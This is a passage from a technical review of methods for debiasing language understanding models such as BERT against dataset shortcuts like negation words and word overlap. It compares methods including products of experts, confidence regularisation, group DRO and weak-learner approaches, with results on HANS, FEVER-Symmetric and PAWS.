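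Calibrating the bias-only model before using it can improve debiasing. Temperature scaling divides all the model's logits by a single learnt number, while Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible transformation of its probabilities. On FEVER, Dirichlet calibration reduced a standard measure of the claim-only model's calibration error from 7.11 to 1.73. With this calibration, the score of BERT trained in a product with the claim-only model rose from 62.0% to 65.9% on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric and from 65.9% to 69.1% on the second. BERT scored 56.5% and 63.9% without any debiasing.

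The evidence from MNLI is weaker. With the word-overlap model, calibration raised the product's HANS score by 2.6 points, less than the 3.4-point standard deviation across the uncalibrated runs. With the hypothesis-only model, calibration made no difference on a hard subset selected with a classifier. Calibration lowered the learned-mixin's HANS score, but this does not contradict the theory because the learned-mixin's exponent already alters the bias-only probabilities. Results on images were inconsistent.

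The results fit the second theorem better. Calibrating the overconfident word-overlap model raised the product's accuracy on the ordinary MNLI test data from 82.8% to 84.1%, while calibrating the underconfident hypothesis-only model lowered it from 83.2% to 82.7%.

### Bias-only models that learn the task

Calibration can't help if the bias-only model captures more than the shortcut. Training puts less pressure on the main model to learn whatever the bias-only model predicts well, including legitimate parts of the task. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021), which starts from the same factorisation, warns of this.

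In experiments by He et al., how much accuracy fell on the ordinary MNLI data depended on the main model. With a bag-of-words classifier as the bias-only model, BERT fell only from 84.5% to 82.1%, while a smaller network that compares words across the two sentences but ignores word order fell from 72.2% to 56.3%. The objective discouraged nearly everything the smaller network could learn, because most of it was already in the bag of words, whereas BERT could draw on word order and context.

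In their 2020 paper, Clark and colleagues tried their two-stage method with a lower-capacity, general-purpose model as the bias-only model, instead of one designed around a particular shortcut. The main model always performed poorly, sometimes close to chance. They think the smaller model, trained alone, had learnt much of the real task, so the main model learnt to avoid valid ways of solving it.

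## What other training objectives discourage shortcuts?

Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych designed confidence regularisation, the method of *Mind the Trade-off*, to avoid the loss of useful training signal caused by a product of experts. It uses every training example but lowers the main model's target confidence on examples that follow the shortcut. Other methods leave the labels unchanged and act on the model's internal representation of a sentence, on groups of examples, on single words or on the finished model's predictions.

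### Confidence regularisation

The method needs a bias-only model, a teacher and a main model. The teacher is a BERT model trained in the ordinary way, and it assigns a probability to each label for every training example. The main model has the same architecture and learns to reproduce these probabilities instead of the original labels. Training one model on another's probabilities is called distillation, or self-distillation when the two models have the same architecture.

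Before distillation, the researchers soften the teacher's probabilities. Let *t*(*k*) be the teacher's probability for label *k*, and let the bias weight *β* be the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The main model's target is

*S*(*k*) = *t*(*k*)^(1 − *β*) / Σ *t*(*j*)^(1 − *β*)

Suppose the teacher outputs 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, with the correct label first. If the bias weight is 0.8, the exponent is 0.2, which turns the three numbers into 0.98, 0.55 and 0.55. Dividing by their sum gives a target of about 0.47, 0.26 and 0.26. If the bias weight is 0.1, the target is about 0.87, 0.06 and 0.06, which is close to the teacher's output. A weight of 1 would make the target uniform.

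The gradient on each logit is the main model's probability for that label minus the target. In the first case, if the main model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.47 = +0.33, so training lowers that probability. A product of experts never does this, because its gradient on the correct label's logit is never positive.

This weakens the shortcut in the 100 hypotheses with "not". The bias-only model gives contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. If the teacher always gives the correct label 0.9, the target for each of the 90 contradictions is 0.40 for contradiction and 0.30 for each other label, while each of the ten counterexamples keeps a target of about 0.89 for its correct label. Averaged over all 100, the target is 0.37 for contradiction and 0.32 for each of the others, so "not" by itself barely predicts the label. The correct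 label still has the highest target in every example, so the main model can keep learning from the 90 contradictions.

The method requires the researcher to know the shortcut well enough to build a bias-only model, as a product of experts does. It has no strength setting to tune, unlike the learned-mixin's entropy penalty.

With a word-overlap model as the bias-only model, BERT's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.1% on HANS and stayed at 84.3% on the MNLI development data. A product of experts with the same bias-only model reached 69.2% on HANS but lost 1.6 points on the matched MNLI test.

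Utama and colleagues also ran the two parts of the method separately. Self-distillation alone uses the teacher's unsoftened probabilities. Reweighting alone keeps the original labels and weights each example by the softened probability of its correct label.

| Training method | MNLI (matched development data) | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation alone | 84.6 | 64.4 |
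| Reweighting alone | 84.7 | 65.3 |
| Both (confidence regularisation) | 84.3 | 69.1 |

The separate gains of 3.3 and 4.2 points add up to nearly the full 8.0-point gain. Self-distillation alone does not use the bias-only model, so roughly 40% of the improvement seems to come from something other than knowledge of the shortcut.

Confidence regularisation also improved calibration on ordinary data. BERT's calibration error fell from 9.0 to 5.4 on matched MNLI and from 8.5 to 5.6 on mismatched MNLI. The product reduced it only to 7.7 and 7.6, and the learned-mixin increased it to 9.9 and 9.5. But softer targets would make any overconfident model less confident, so better calibration is weak evidence that the model relies less on the shortcut.

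Confidence regularisation helped much less on the Quora question pairs, where the shortcut is very common. The bias-only model classified almost 80% of the training pairs correctly from word overlap. On 53% of all pairs it was correct with a probability above 0.8, compared with 12% in MNLI. Many targets were therefore nearly uniform, and the main model learned little from them. Confidence regularisation raised accuracy on the PAWS pairs that are not paraphrases from 9.8% to 19.8%, while the product of experts raised it to 49.9%. However, the product of experts lowered accuracy on the true paraphrases from 96.9% to 71.0%, compared with 91.0% for confidence regularisation.

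*Mitigating Spurious Correlation in Natural Language Understanding with Counterfactual Inference* (Udomcharoenchaikit, Ponwitayarat and colleagues, 2022) later replicated the method with a different bias-only model, a logistic regression on three overlap features, and found a much smaller benefit on HANS. In this replication, HANS accuracy was 66.3%, compared with 65.6% for ordinary BERT and 69.9% for product of experts. Gains on FEVER-Symmetric were close to the original ones. The HANS result may therefore depend heavily on the distribution of the bias-only model's confidence, which the method uses as an exponent.

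Labels can be softened without a bias-only model. He, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding*, treat any example on which an ordinary teacher model is more than 90% confident as a likely shortcut example. They move part of its label to an extra dummy class, which they ignore at test time. The method assumes that high confidence is a sign of a shortcut, so the shortcut doesn't have to be named. HANS accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.1%, but MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.2%, presumably because many examples are easy for legitimate reasons.

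### Reversing the gradient of a hypothesis-only classifier

A more direct approach is to make the model's representation of the hypothesis useless for predicting the label without the premise. Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, start from a different task: predicting the premise from the hypothesis and the label. A cue such as "not" is no help there, because the label is already given. By Bayes' rule,

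log P(premise | label, hypothesis) = log P(label | premise, hypothesis) + log P(premise | hypothesis) − log P(label | hypothesis)

They treat the middle term as a constant because they assume the two sentences are independent when the label is unknown. This assumption hardly holds for SNLI, where workers wrote each hypothesis for a particular premise. Dropping the constant leaves the ordinary NLI objective minus the log-probability from a hypothesis-only classifier.

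In this method, the classifier shares the hypothesis encoder with the main model and learns to predict the label from the encoder's output. Its gradient passes back into the encoder with the sign reversed, so the encoder changes in the direction that makes the classifier worse. The encoder has to be shared because subtracting the output of a separate, frozen classifier would change nothing, for the same reason that log *b*(*y*) drops out of the gradient in a product of experts. Two settings control the strength of the reversal. The researcher has to know that the shortcut lies in the hypothesis, but not which words carry it.

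In an artificial test, the premise and hypothesis were single letters, and the premise entailed the hypothesis if the letters matched. In the training data, every entailed hypothesis had a "c" added at the end. A model trained normally learnt to rely on the "c" and scored 50% on test data without it. Gradient reversal had no effect at low strength but raised accuracy to 100% at high strength. A product of experts gets no gradient when the shortcut is always right, but gradient reversal can still work because it penalises the encoder for representing the "c".

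Results on real data were mixed. Belinkov and colleagues trained InferSent, a recurrent network that predates BERT, on SNLI and tested it on 12 datasets. Gradient reversal beat ordinary training on nine of them, but the gain was under 2 points on eight. It was 6.5 points on the ninth, whose hypothesis cues differ greatly from SNLI's. However, the researchers had chosen the settings using each target dataset's own development data. On SNLI-hard, the counterpart of MNLI-hard, accuracy fell by 1.75 points, and by 4.2 points with stronger settings. This may be because SNLI-hard still contains artefacts that help the ordinary model, or because the reversal removed useful information about the hypothesis.

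The reversal also failed to remove the cues. In *On Adversarial Removal of Hypothesis-only Bias in Natural Language Inference*, Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019) froze the debiased encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its output. The new classifier did almost as well as one trained from scratch with its own encoder, even though the classifier used during debiasing performed poorly. Debiasing had made the cues hard for the classifier used in training to detect, but left them available to others. A classifier reached 63.3% accuracy even on the output of an encoder with random weights, compared with 34.3% from always choosing the most frequent label. The word vectors that go into the encoder already carry the cues, and the training never changed them.

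A second version replaces the premise with a random one in some training pairs and reverses the gradient when the model learns to predict the original label anyway. At one setting, this weakened the link between ten typical contradiction words and the model's contradiction predictions by 43% to 88%. But SNLI accuracy fell from 84.2% to 78.3% even at the setting that worked best on the validation data. A neutral pair will often still be neutral with a random premise, so the method can penalise correct answers.

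### Projecting away what a bag of words predicts

Zhou and Bansal tried gradient reversal on the word vectors and found little benefit. They argue that many shortcuts arise when the model combines words. For example, a model can detect that two sentences share most of their words even if no single word favours a label. They therefore leave the word vectors intact and restrict how the final classifier uses them.

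Their method, which adapts a technique from image classification called HEX, trains a bag-of-words sub-model next to the main model. The sub-model receives the same words without their order. The final classifier produces one output from both representations, *F*_A, and another from the bag of words alone, *F*_G, with zeros in place of the main representation. The projection removes from the first output everything that lies in the direction of the second:

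*F*_L = (I − *F*_G (*F*_Gᵀ *F*_G)⁻¹ *F*_Gᵀ) *F*_A

For a single pair of vectors, this means subtracting the joint output's component along the bag-of-words vector. Suppose the bag of words gives contradiction, neutral and entailment scores of 2, −1 and −1, and the joint output is 3, 1 and −4. Their dot product is 9 and the squared length of the bag-of-words vector is 6, so the component is 1.5 times that vector, or 3, −1.5 and −1.5. Subtracting it leaves 0, 2.5 and −2.5, which moves the highest score from contradiction to neutral. Training minimises a weighted combination of the losses on *F*_L and *F*_G, so the main model has to supply something that the bag of words can't. At test time, the classifier uses only the main representation.

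The researcher doesn't have to name a shortcut, but has to assume that a model can detect it without word order. Negation and word overlap both fit this assumption, and accuracy on counterexamples to both improved, while accuracy on MNLI fell by 1.4 points. Like any bag-of-words model, the sub-model also captures some real evidence. Zhou and Bansal applied the method only to networks that encode each sentence separately. BERT compares the two sentences throughout its layers, and they doubted that it has a single vector on which the projection would work as well.

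### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Ordinary training can leave a model with a high error rate on counterexamples to a shortcut because they are rare. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) divided their MNLI data into six groups by label and by whether the example contained "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". The smallest group, entailments with a negation, had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples. A model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.7 points of average training accuracy.

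Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

minimise over models: max over groups *g* of (average loss on group *g*)

This is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the six groups, since that mixture would consist entirely of the group with the highest loss. The method doesn't need a bias-only model. It focuses on whichever group the main model currently does worst on.

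The objective alone made almost no difference. BERT is large enough to fit nearly every training example, and a model with no training errors has a low loss in every group. Group DRO only helped when Sagawa and colleagues stopped training after a few passes, before the model had memorised the data:

| Training method | Worst group, training | Worst group, test | Average, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, until convergence | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
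| Group DRO, until convergence | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

With early stopping, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group by 11.7 points and lowered average accuracy by 1.4 points. Early stopping alone did not have this effect. A stronger penalty on large weights, another way to limit memorisation, worked on two image datasets but not for BERT on MNLI. The test examples come from the same source as the training data, so these results don't show how the model would perform on a purpose-built test such as HANS.

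Group DRO requires more detailed knowledge than the other methods here because every example needs a group label during training, though not afterward. A word search is enough to find four negation words, but a shortcut that no simple program can detect would require manual annotation.

A model may also fit a small group in training and still do badly on new examples from it. In one image experiment, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore propose adding *C*/√*n* to each group's loss, where *n* is the group's size and *C* is a tunable constant. This gives small groups more weight in training even when their training loss is low.

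### Masking influential words

Group DRO needs someone to specify the shortcut in advance. Divergence-based regularisation looks for it automatically among the words that most influence an ordinary model's predictions. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) first trains BERT normally. It then selects the three most influential tokens (words or parts of words) in each example using integrated gradients, a technique that estimates how much each token contributes to the prediction.

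A small bias-only model next learns to predict the label from those three tokens. The more uneven its probabilities, the higher the example's shortcut score, which runs from 0 to 1. In each pass through the data, the training procedure hides the three tokens with a probability equal to that score. The main model processes the original and the masked version, and its loss is

ordinary loss + *λ* × JSD(prediction on the original, prediction on the masked version)

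JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if two distributions are equal and increases the more they differ. Suppose the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on the original but only 0.4 on the masked version, with the rest split evenly between the other two labels. The ordinary loss is 0.11 and the divergence is 0.15. With *λ* = 1.5, the value used for MNLI, the penalty is 0.22, so most of the loss comes from the model's dependence on the three tokens.

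Li and colleagues reported these accuracies for BERT:

| Test | Ordinary training | Divergence-based regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.5 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 68.6 |
| MNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 86.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.1 | 66.4 |
| Quora | 91.0 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.8 |

They give no standard deviations, although HANS scores vary by a point or more between runs of the same method. They also claim the best HANS result among the debiasing methods they compare, but their table lists 68.7% for a method from 2022. Confidence regularisation had reached 69.1% in 2020. Since the newer method doesn't score higher, its advantage is that nobody has to name the shortcut.

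It is also doubtful whether the three tokens are shortcuts. Influential words are often relevant, as in Li and colleagues' own example of "excellent" in a film review. Hiding a "not" can change the correct answer, but the penalty still discourages the model from changing its answer. Masking the tokens in every example, regardless of its shortcut score, eliminated the gain on the first version of FEVER-Symmetric.

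As evidence that the tokens contain shortcuts, they report that the bias-only model reached 97% accuracy on MNLI examples from three tokens, compared with the 84.5% that BERT achieves on new examples with both sentences. But the 97% was measured on training examples, which BERT had already seen, and the correct labels had guided the choice of tokens. The figure probably reflects BERT's memory of the examples more than how well three tokens predict the label.

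### Subtracting the shortcut at prediction time

All of these methods require training a new model. Counterfactual inference, the main subject of the paper by Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues, corrects the predictions of an existing one. It compares the main model's prediction with what the shortcut alone would have predicted. In the more effective of two versions, the score for each label is

main model's probability − *c* × bias-only model's probability

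For the premise "The nurse near the singer walked" and the hypothesis "The singer walked", suppose the main model gives entailment 0.55, neutral 0.40 and contradiction 0.05, while a bias-only model that uses word overlap gives 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. With *c* = 0.3, subtracting *c* times the bias-only probabilities from the main model's gives scores of 0.31, 0.37 and 0.02, so the prediction changes from entailment to neutral. The researchers set *c* on ordinary validation data by making the scaled bias-only prediction match the main model's as closely as possible, so they don't need out-of-domain examples to tune it. They still need to know the shortcut to build the bias-only model.

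For BERT with ordinary training, subtraction raised HANS accuracy from 65.6% to 68.1% and barely changed MNLI accuracy. The other version, which combines the two models' outputs before subtracting the part due to the shortcut, reached 66.7%. On FEVER-Symmetric, the gains were under one point.

The correction can only change a prediction if the main model gives another label a reasonable probability. If BERT gave entailment a probability of 0.98 in the example above, the same subtraction would leave entailment well ahead. This may explain why the method helped more with models that confidence regularisation had already made less certain. The subtraction raised these models' HANS accuracy from 66.3% to 71.0%, but lowered their accuracy on the ordinary FEVER data from 86.4% to 80.7%. The best HANS result, 72.2%, came from applying the subtraction to a model trained with a product of experts.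 That model was still right on only 20% of the non-entailment examples in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.

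## Can a model be debiased when the shortcut has not been named?

Most of the methods above require the researcher to already know the shortcut. From 2020, several groups replaced this knowledge with the assumption that a shortcut is simpler than the task, so a small or barely trained model will learn it first. The examples that this weak model gets right are then probably the ones to discount, and the ones it gets wrong are probably counterexamples to the shortcut. The weak model can replace the bias-only model in a product of experts or a weighted loss.

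### Do models learn shortcuts first?

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) tested the assumption by planting a shortcut in MNLI. A digit was added to the hypothesis in 30% of the examples and matched the label in 60% to 90% of those. BERT learnt to rely on the digit after a small part of the training, getting nearly every test example right when the digit matched the label and nearly every one wrong when it was misleading. The effect was clearest when the digit matched 90% of the time.

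Image classifiers behave in a similar way, but only if the shortcut is easier to learn than the task. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) used handwritten digits in which each digit usually had its own colour. A network trained to recognise the digit scored 50.3% on randomly coloured digits, compared with 96.4% for a network trained without the correlation. When the task was instead to name the colour, with the digit as the shortcut, accuracy was 99.97%. The correlation was present in both cases, but the network did not need the digit when the colour was easier to learn.

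The loss also reflects the order of learning. When colour was the shortcut, the loss quickly fell almost to zero on examples that fit the shortcut, but on counterexamples it rose at first and fell only later.

Both experiments used planted shortcuts that are about as simple as a shortcut can be. Clark and colleagues concede in their 2020 paper that natural shortcuts are not guaranteed to be simple. They expect complicated shortcuts to matter less, because models are less likely to learn them.

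### Weak models for language tasks

Utama and colleagues' weak model is a copy of BERT trained for three passes on 2,000 of MNLI's 392,000 examples. A single pass over 5,000 examples did not work, because most of the model's predictions had a probability of about 0.4, barely above the one third expected from guessing. They therefore looked for a combination of sample size and passes that gave 60% to 70% accuracy on the rest of the training data and a probability above 0.9 for over 90% of predictions.

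Such a model is badly overconfident, and Xiong and colleagues later found that overconfidence in the bias-only model can harm a product of experts. Ordinary BERT scored 61.5% on HANS and 84.5% on MNLI. Training it in a product with the weak model raised accuracy on HANS to 68.5% but lowered accuracy on ordinary data, MNLI, to 80.7%. A product with a word-overlap model had scored 67.9% on HANS and 82.9% on MNLI. The weak model also worked with a weighted loss (68.6% on HANS) and with confidence regularisation (67.7%).

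To recover some of the loss on MNLI, Utama and colleagues gradually reduced the weak model's influence. They raised its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8 during training. The product's MNLI accuracy rose to 81.9%, but its HANS accuracy fell to 66.8%. In an experiment on the Quora question pairs, they let the power fall to zero, and the benefit on PAWS disappeared. BERT evidently still learns the shortcut late in training as the weak model's influence fades.

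A weak model may pick up several shortcuts at once, an advantage over targeting one. Utama and colleagues tested their MNLI models on four other NLI datasets. Confidence regularisation aimed at word overlap lowered accuracy by about half a point on two of them. With the weak model instead, accuracy rose on all four, by 1.1 points on average. These differences are small, and on two of the datasets the two versions are only about a point apart.

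Sanh and colleagues limited the model's size instead of its data. Their weak learner has 4 million parameters, compared with BERT's 110 million, and reaches 67% accuracy after training on all of MNLI. They sorted 1,000 training examples on which it was confidently wrong, and the errors matched the two best-known shortcuts. In 46% of the examples it had predicted contradiction, nearly always when the hypothesis contained a negation. In 51% it had predicted entailment, mostly when the two sentences shared at least five words. They also noticed, without having been told to look for it, that words such as "dull" and "boring" often went with a prediction of contradiction.

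Training BERT in a product of experts with this model raised its accuracy on the non-entailment half of HANS from 26.7% to 56.4%, but lowered its accuracy on the entailment half from 98.1% to 81.1%. Adding the ordinary loss with a weight of 0.3 made both changes smaller, giving 41.4% on the non-entailment half and 94.5% on the entailment half. On MNLI-hard, the product barely changed accuracy (76.5%, compared with 77.0% for ordinary BERT), and the mixed loss reached 77.6%.

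The method fails if the weak learner is too strong. Sanh and colleagues tried weak learners with up to 41 million parameters. With the largest, the main model got 97% of the non-entailment half of HANS right, but only 3% of the entailment half and 28% of MNLI, which is worse than guessing. The larger weak learner was confidently right so often that the main model learnt mostly from the weak learner's few errors, and ended up predicting the opposite of what the shortcut would suggest.

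Clark and colleagues had run into the same problem when they trained a weak model first and froze it. Their solution, the mixed-capacity ensemble, trains a small and a large model together. The loss is

ensemble loss + 0.2 × loss of the small model alone

Either model could learn the shortcut, but the second term falls only if the small model learns it. The large model can then specialise in what the small one can't represent.

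Nothing so far prevents the large model from learning the shortcut as well. Clark and colleagues therefore give each model its own final classifier, which they fit to predict the label as well as possible from that model's output alone. Suppose "not" indicates contradiction with probability 0.9 and the other two labels with probability 0.05 each. If both models detect the "not", both classifiers output these probabilities, and their product gives contradiction a probability of 0.994. That is too confident, and the average loss on hypotheses with "not" is 0.58 instead of the 0.39 that a single detector would give. Training can reduce the loss by removing the information from one of the models. This requires passing gradients through the fitting of the classifiers, which makes BERT take about 1.3 times as long to train.

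The method did best on visual questions, raising accuracy on VQA-CP from 57.7% to 68.4%, close to the 70.3% of an ensemble built with knowledge of the shortcut. Without the separately fitted classifiers, accuracy was 59.1%. On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.0% to 64.4%. The method failed when both models had the same capacity, so the researcher still has to decide how simple a shortcut is likely to be. For MNLI, a bag-of-words network worked as the small model, but the lower layers of BERT did not.

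Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, argue that a three-way classifier detects shortcuts poorly. Its probabilities must sum to one, so evidence against two labels counts as evidence for the third. A neutral pair with no negation and little word overlap contains neither shortcut cue, but it can get a confident, correct prediction this way and be mistaken for a shortcut example.

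Their method first trains a small network on all the labels and then one binary classifier, or "bias expert", per label. The contradiction expert, for example, separates contradictions from everything else. If the first network gives an example's correct label the probability *q*, the expert weights the example by *q*^0.2 if it is a contradiction and by (1 − *q*)^0.2 if it is not. The weighting is mild, since a contradiction with *q* = 0.9 gets 0.98 and one with *q* = 0.1 still gets 0.63. It steers the expert towards easy contradictions, and so towards the cues for its own label. The experts' combined output then serves as the bias-only model in a product of experts.

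BERT reached 72.6% on HANS with both the binary classifiers and the weights, compared with 70.0% with only the binary classifiers, 68.5% with only the weights, and 67.9% with neither. On FEVER-Symmetric, accuracy rose from 63.1% to 68.1%. On PAWS, it rose from 33.5% to 58.1%, only 0.7 points above the best earlier result. That small margin is unsurprising because PAWS has two labels, so splitting it into binary tasks changes nothing. On HANS, the model was still right on only 26.4% of the non-entailment examples in which the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise.

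The four methods compare as follows on NLI, with BERT as the main model and a product of experts or a similar ensemble as the objective:

| Method | Weak model | MNLI, before and after | HANS, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utama and colleagues | BERT trained on 2,000 examples | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| Sanh and colleagues | 4-million-parameter network | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| Clark and colleagues (2020) | bag-of-words network, trained jointly | 84.3 → 83.3 (mismatched) | 61.0 → 64.4 |
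| Jeon and colleagues | one binary classifier per label | 84.5 → 82.7 | 62.4 → 72.6 |

### Training on the first model's errors

Two methods from image classification rely on the same assumption but use weights instead of a product. Nam and colleagues' Learning from Failure trains a biased and a debiased network side by side. The biased network uses the loss (1 − *p*^*q*)/*q*, where *p* is its probability for the correct label and *q* is a constant. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by *p*^*q*, so examples the network already gets right count for more, which strengthens whatever it learnt first.

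The debiased network weights each example by

biased network's loss / (biased network's loss + debiased network's loss)

Suppose the biased network gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on a typical example and the debiased network gives it 0.6. Their losses are 0.05 and 0.51, so the example's weight is 0.09. On a counterexample, where the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.3, the weight is 0.71.

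When 99.5% of the coloured digits followed the shortcut, the method raised accuracy on digits in the wrong colour from 28.2% to 63.5%. Group DRO reached 57.1%, although it had access to the colours during training. The method is less reliable on photographs. Jeon and colleagues report that it raised accuracy from 35.3% to 48.2% on a dataset of human actions in which the location is a shortcut, but lowered it from 42.6% to 40.2% on another image dataset, NICO.

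*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) uses a simpler procedure. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that this model gets wrong, and then trains a new model on data in which each of these examples appears several times. Because the second stage only repeats examples, the method can be classed as data-level debiasing as reasonably as model-based debiasing.

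In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 hypotheses with "not" are contradictions, 5 are neutral and 5 are entailments. If the first model predicts contradiction for all of them, it gets ten wrong. Including each of those ten 18 times gives 90 examples of every label, so "not" no longer predicts the label.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on two image datasets and two text datasets, including MNLI with Sagawa and colleagues' negation groups. Worst-group accuracy rose by an average of 16.2 points, but average accuracy fell by 4.2 points. The method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO without using group labels on the training data. It also did better than Learning from Failure.

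The first model has to stop training early enough to make errors. *UNMASK* leaves Just Train Twice out of its experiments on one of the four datasets, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, because BERT's error rate was only about 3% and training did not converge. Liu and colleagues had reported an improvement on the same dataset.

### Easy examples that are sound and hard ones that are wrong

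All six methods treat a weak model's success as a sign of a shortcut, but some examples are easy because the correct reasoning is easy. Clark and colleagues give the example of questions that begin "How many". The answer is a number whatever the picture shows, but their small model learns this and the large one may not. They let the small model rule out answers it rates extremely unlikely before the large model chooses, which raised VQA-CP accuracy from 66.1% to 68.4%. Sanh and colleagues suspect a similar problem in reading comprehension, where the plain product of experts raised the score on one adversarial test by one point and adding back the ordinary loss raised it by three.

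A model's failure on an example is just as ambiguous. Nam and colleagues point out that networks also learn randomly labelled examples late in training, so a mislabelled example has much the same loss curve as a counterexample. Suppose two of the ten apparent counterexamples with "not" are really contradictions that an annotator mislabelled. In the original data, these two are 2% of the examples with "not". After all ten are repeated 18 times, the mislabelled ones are 36 of 270, or 13%. *UNMASK* reports that Just Train Twice lowered the accuracy of an MNLI-trained BERT on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%. Repeated label errors may be part of the reason, though the paper does not examine the cause.

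The main model may not use the shortcut at all. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, compared ordinarily trained main models on MNLI and FEVER with biased models that had either partial input or limited capacity. In about a third to a half of the examples, the biased model did not predict what the main model would do, and the two relied on clearly different parts of the input. They conclude that reducing the weight of every example that a biased model gets right wastes training data.

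That conclusion seems right about the waste, but it does not show that the methods fail. If the biased model predicts the main model's behaviour on the other half to two thirds, discounting those examples could still help more than the waste hurts. The conclusion does suggest discounting fewer examples.

Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2023), in *Guide the Learner*, try to do this by comparing the models' reasons. For each example, they estimate how much every token contributes to the biased model's prediction and to the main model's. The cosine similarity *ρ* between the two sets of scores is 1 if both models rely on the same tokens in the same proportions, and near 0 if they rely on different ones. The loss is

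*ρ*\* × product-of-experts loss + *α* × (1 − *ρ*\*) × ordinary loss

where *ρ*\* is *ρ* raised to a power that depends on the ensemble's probability for the correct label. Suppose *ρ* is 0.3. If the ensemble gives the correct label 0.95, *ρ*\* is about 0.32 (with the settings used for MNLI), and the example counts mostly through the ordinary loss. The biased model was right, but apparently for other reasons. If the ensemble gives the correct label only 0.1, *ρ*\* is 0.89, and the product takes over, so that the main model learns from the biased model's mistake.

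With Sanh and colleagues' small network as the biased model, this gave 68.1% on HANS and 82.8% on MNLI. A fixed mixture of the two losses gave 66.6% and 83.3%, so comparing the tokens gained 1.5 points on HANS and lost 0.5 points on MNLI. On FEVER-Symmetric, it raised accuracy from 65.2% to 67.0%, a gain smaller than the standard deviation across runs, which was about 2 points.

On FEVER, Modarressi and colleagues used a claim-only model, which requires knowing that the shortcut lies in the claim. With the fixed mixture, using this model gave 65.2%, compared with 62.6% for the small general-purpose network. Knowing where the shortcut lay therefore helped at least as much as the token comparison, though the runs vary too much to rank the two with confidence.

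### Settings chosen with knowledge of the shortcut

These methods can train a model without anyone naming the shortcut, but someone still has to choose their settings. If that choice is based on accuracy on HANS or a similar test, it relies on knowledge of the shortcut.

Just Train Twice explicitly requires the shortcut to be named. Liu and colleagues choose the number of initial training steps and the number of repetitions by accuracy on the worst group in a validation set, which requires shortcut labels for that set. They found these labels essential, both for their own method and for related ones. Labeling the validation set still takes less work than labeling the training set, which is much larger.

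Clark and colleagues used out-of-domain data to tune this method, as they had for the learned-mixin, but they set the weight of the small model's loss to 0.2 in all their experiments and did no tuning on HANS.

Bias Experts uses an exponent in the weights of 0.2 for MNLI, 0.01 for FEVER and 0.3 for Quora. Raising it from 0 to 0.2 increased HANS accuracy from 70.0% to 72.6% but changed MNLI accuracy by only 0.1 points, so ordinary validation data would give little reason to prefer 0.2. Jeon and colleagues leave tuning without leaking information about the bias to future work. Modarressi and colleagues tried 24 combinations of two settings. They say the main limitation of their method is that it needs many runs because of the high variance in accuracy. Ordinary MNLI accuracy hardly varies between runs, however, which suggests that out-of-domain scores guided the choice.

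Utama and colleagues are the clear exception because they chose the weak model's sample size and number of training passes from the training data alone, using that model's accuracy and confidence. Their HANS scores of 67% to 70% are therefore probably the best estimate of how well a debiased BERT does when nobody knows the shortcut.

### Finding and naming the shortcut first

A weak model gives each example a probability but no explanation, so a researcher can't easily check whether the model has learned a shortcut or part of the task itself. *UNMASK* (August 2026) describes an automated way to name candidate shortcuts and test them.

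A large language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a test for "never" in the hypothesis. After removing duplicates and repairing faulty code, the pipeline runs every test on 5,000 MNLI examples. It keeps the patterns that are significantly associated with a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. Ten patterns remained, including three forms of word overlap, negation in the hypothesis and the length of the hypothesis.

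The pipeline next tests whether a classifier uses each pattern. It checks whether the classifier over-predicts the associated label on counterexamples. A language model then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. Code verifies that the pattern is gone, and a second language model verifies the label. A pattern counts as exploited if the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

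BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa exploited six. Three cues for contradiction affected BERT but not RoBERTa. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, multiplied the odds of its label by about ten but affected neither model. A method that discounted examples because of that association would have had no bias to correct in either model.

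The check depends on the quality of the edits. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 kept the correct label. The other six could lower the average probability by up to six points, twice the threshold, even for a perfect classifier. Some patterns were still rejected, so these errors did not make every pattern pass. The edits also remove several patterns at once where they occur together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

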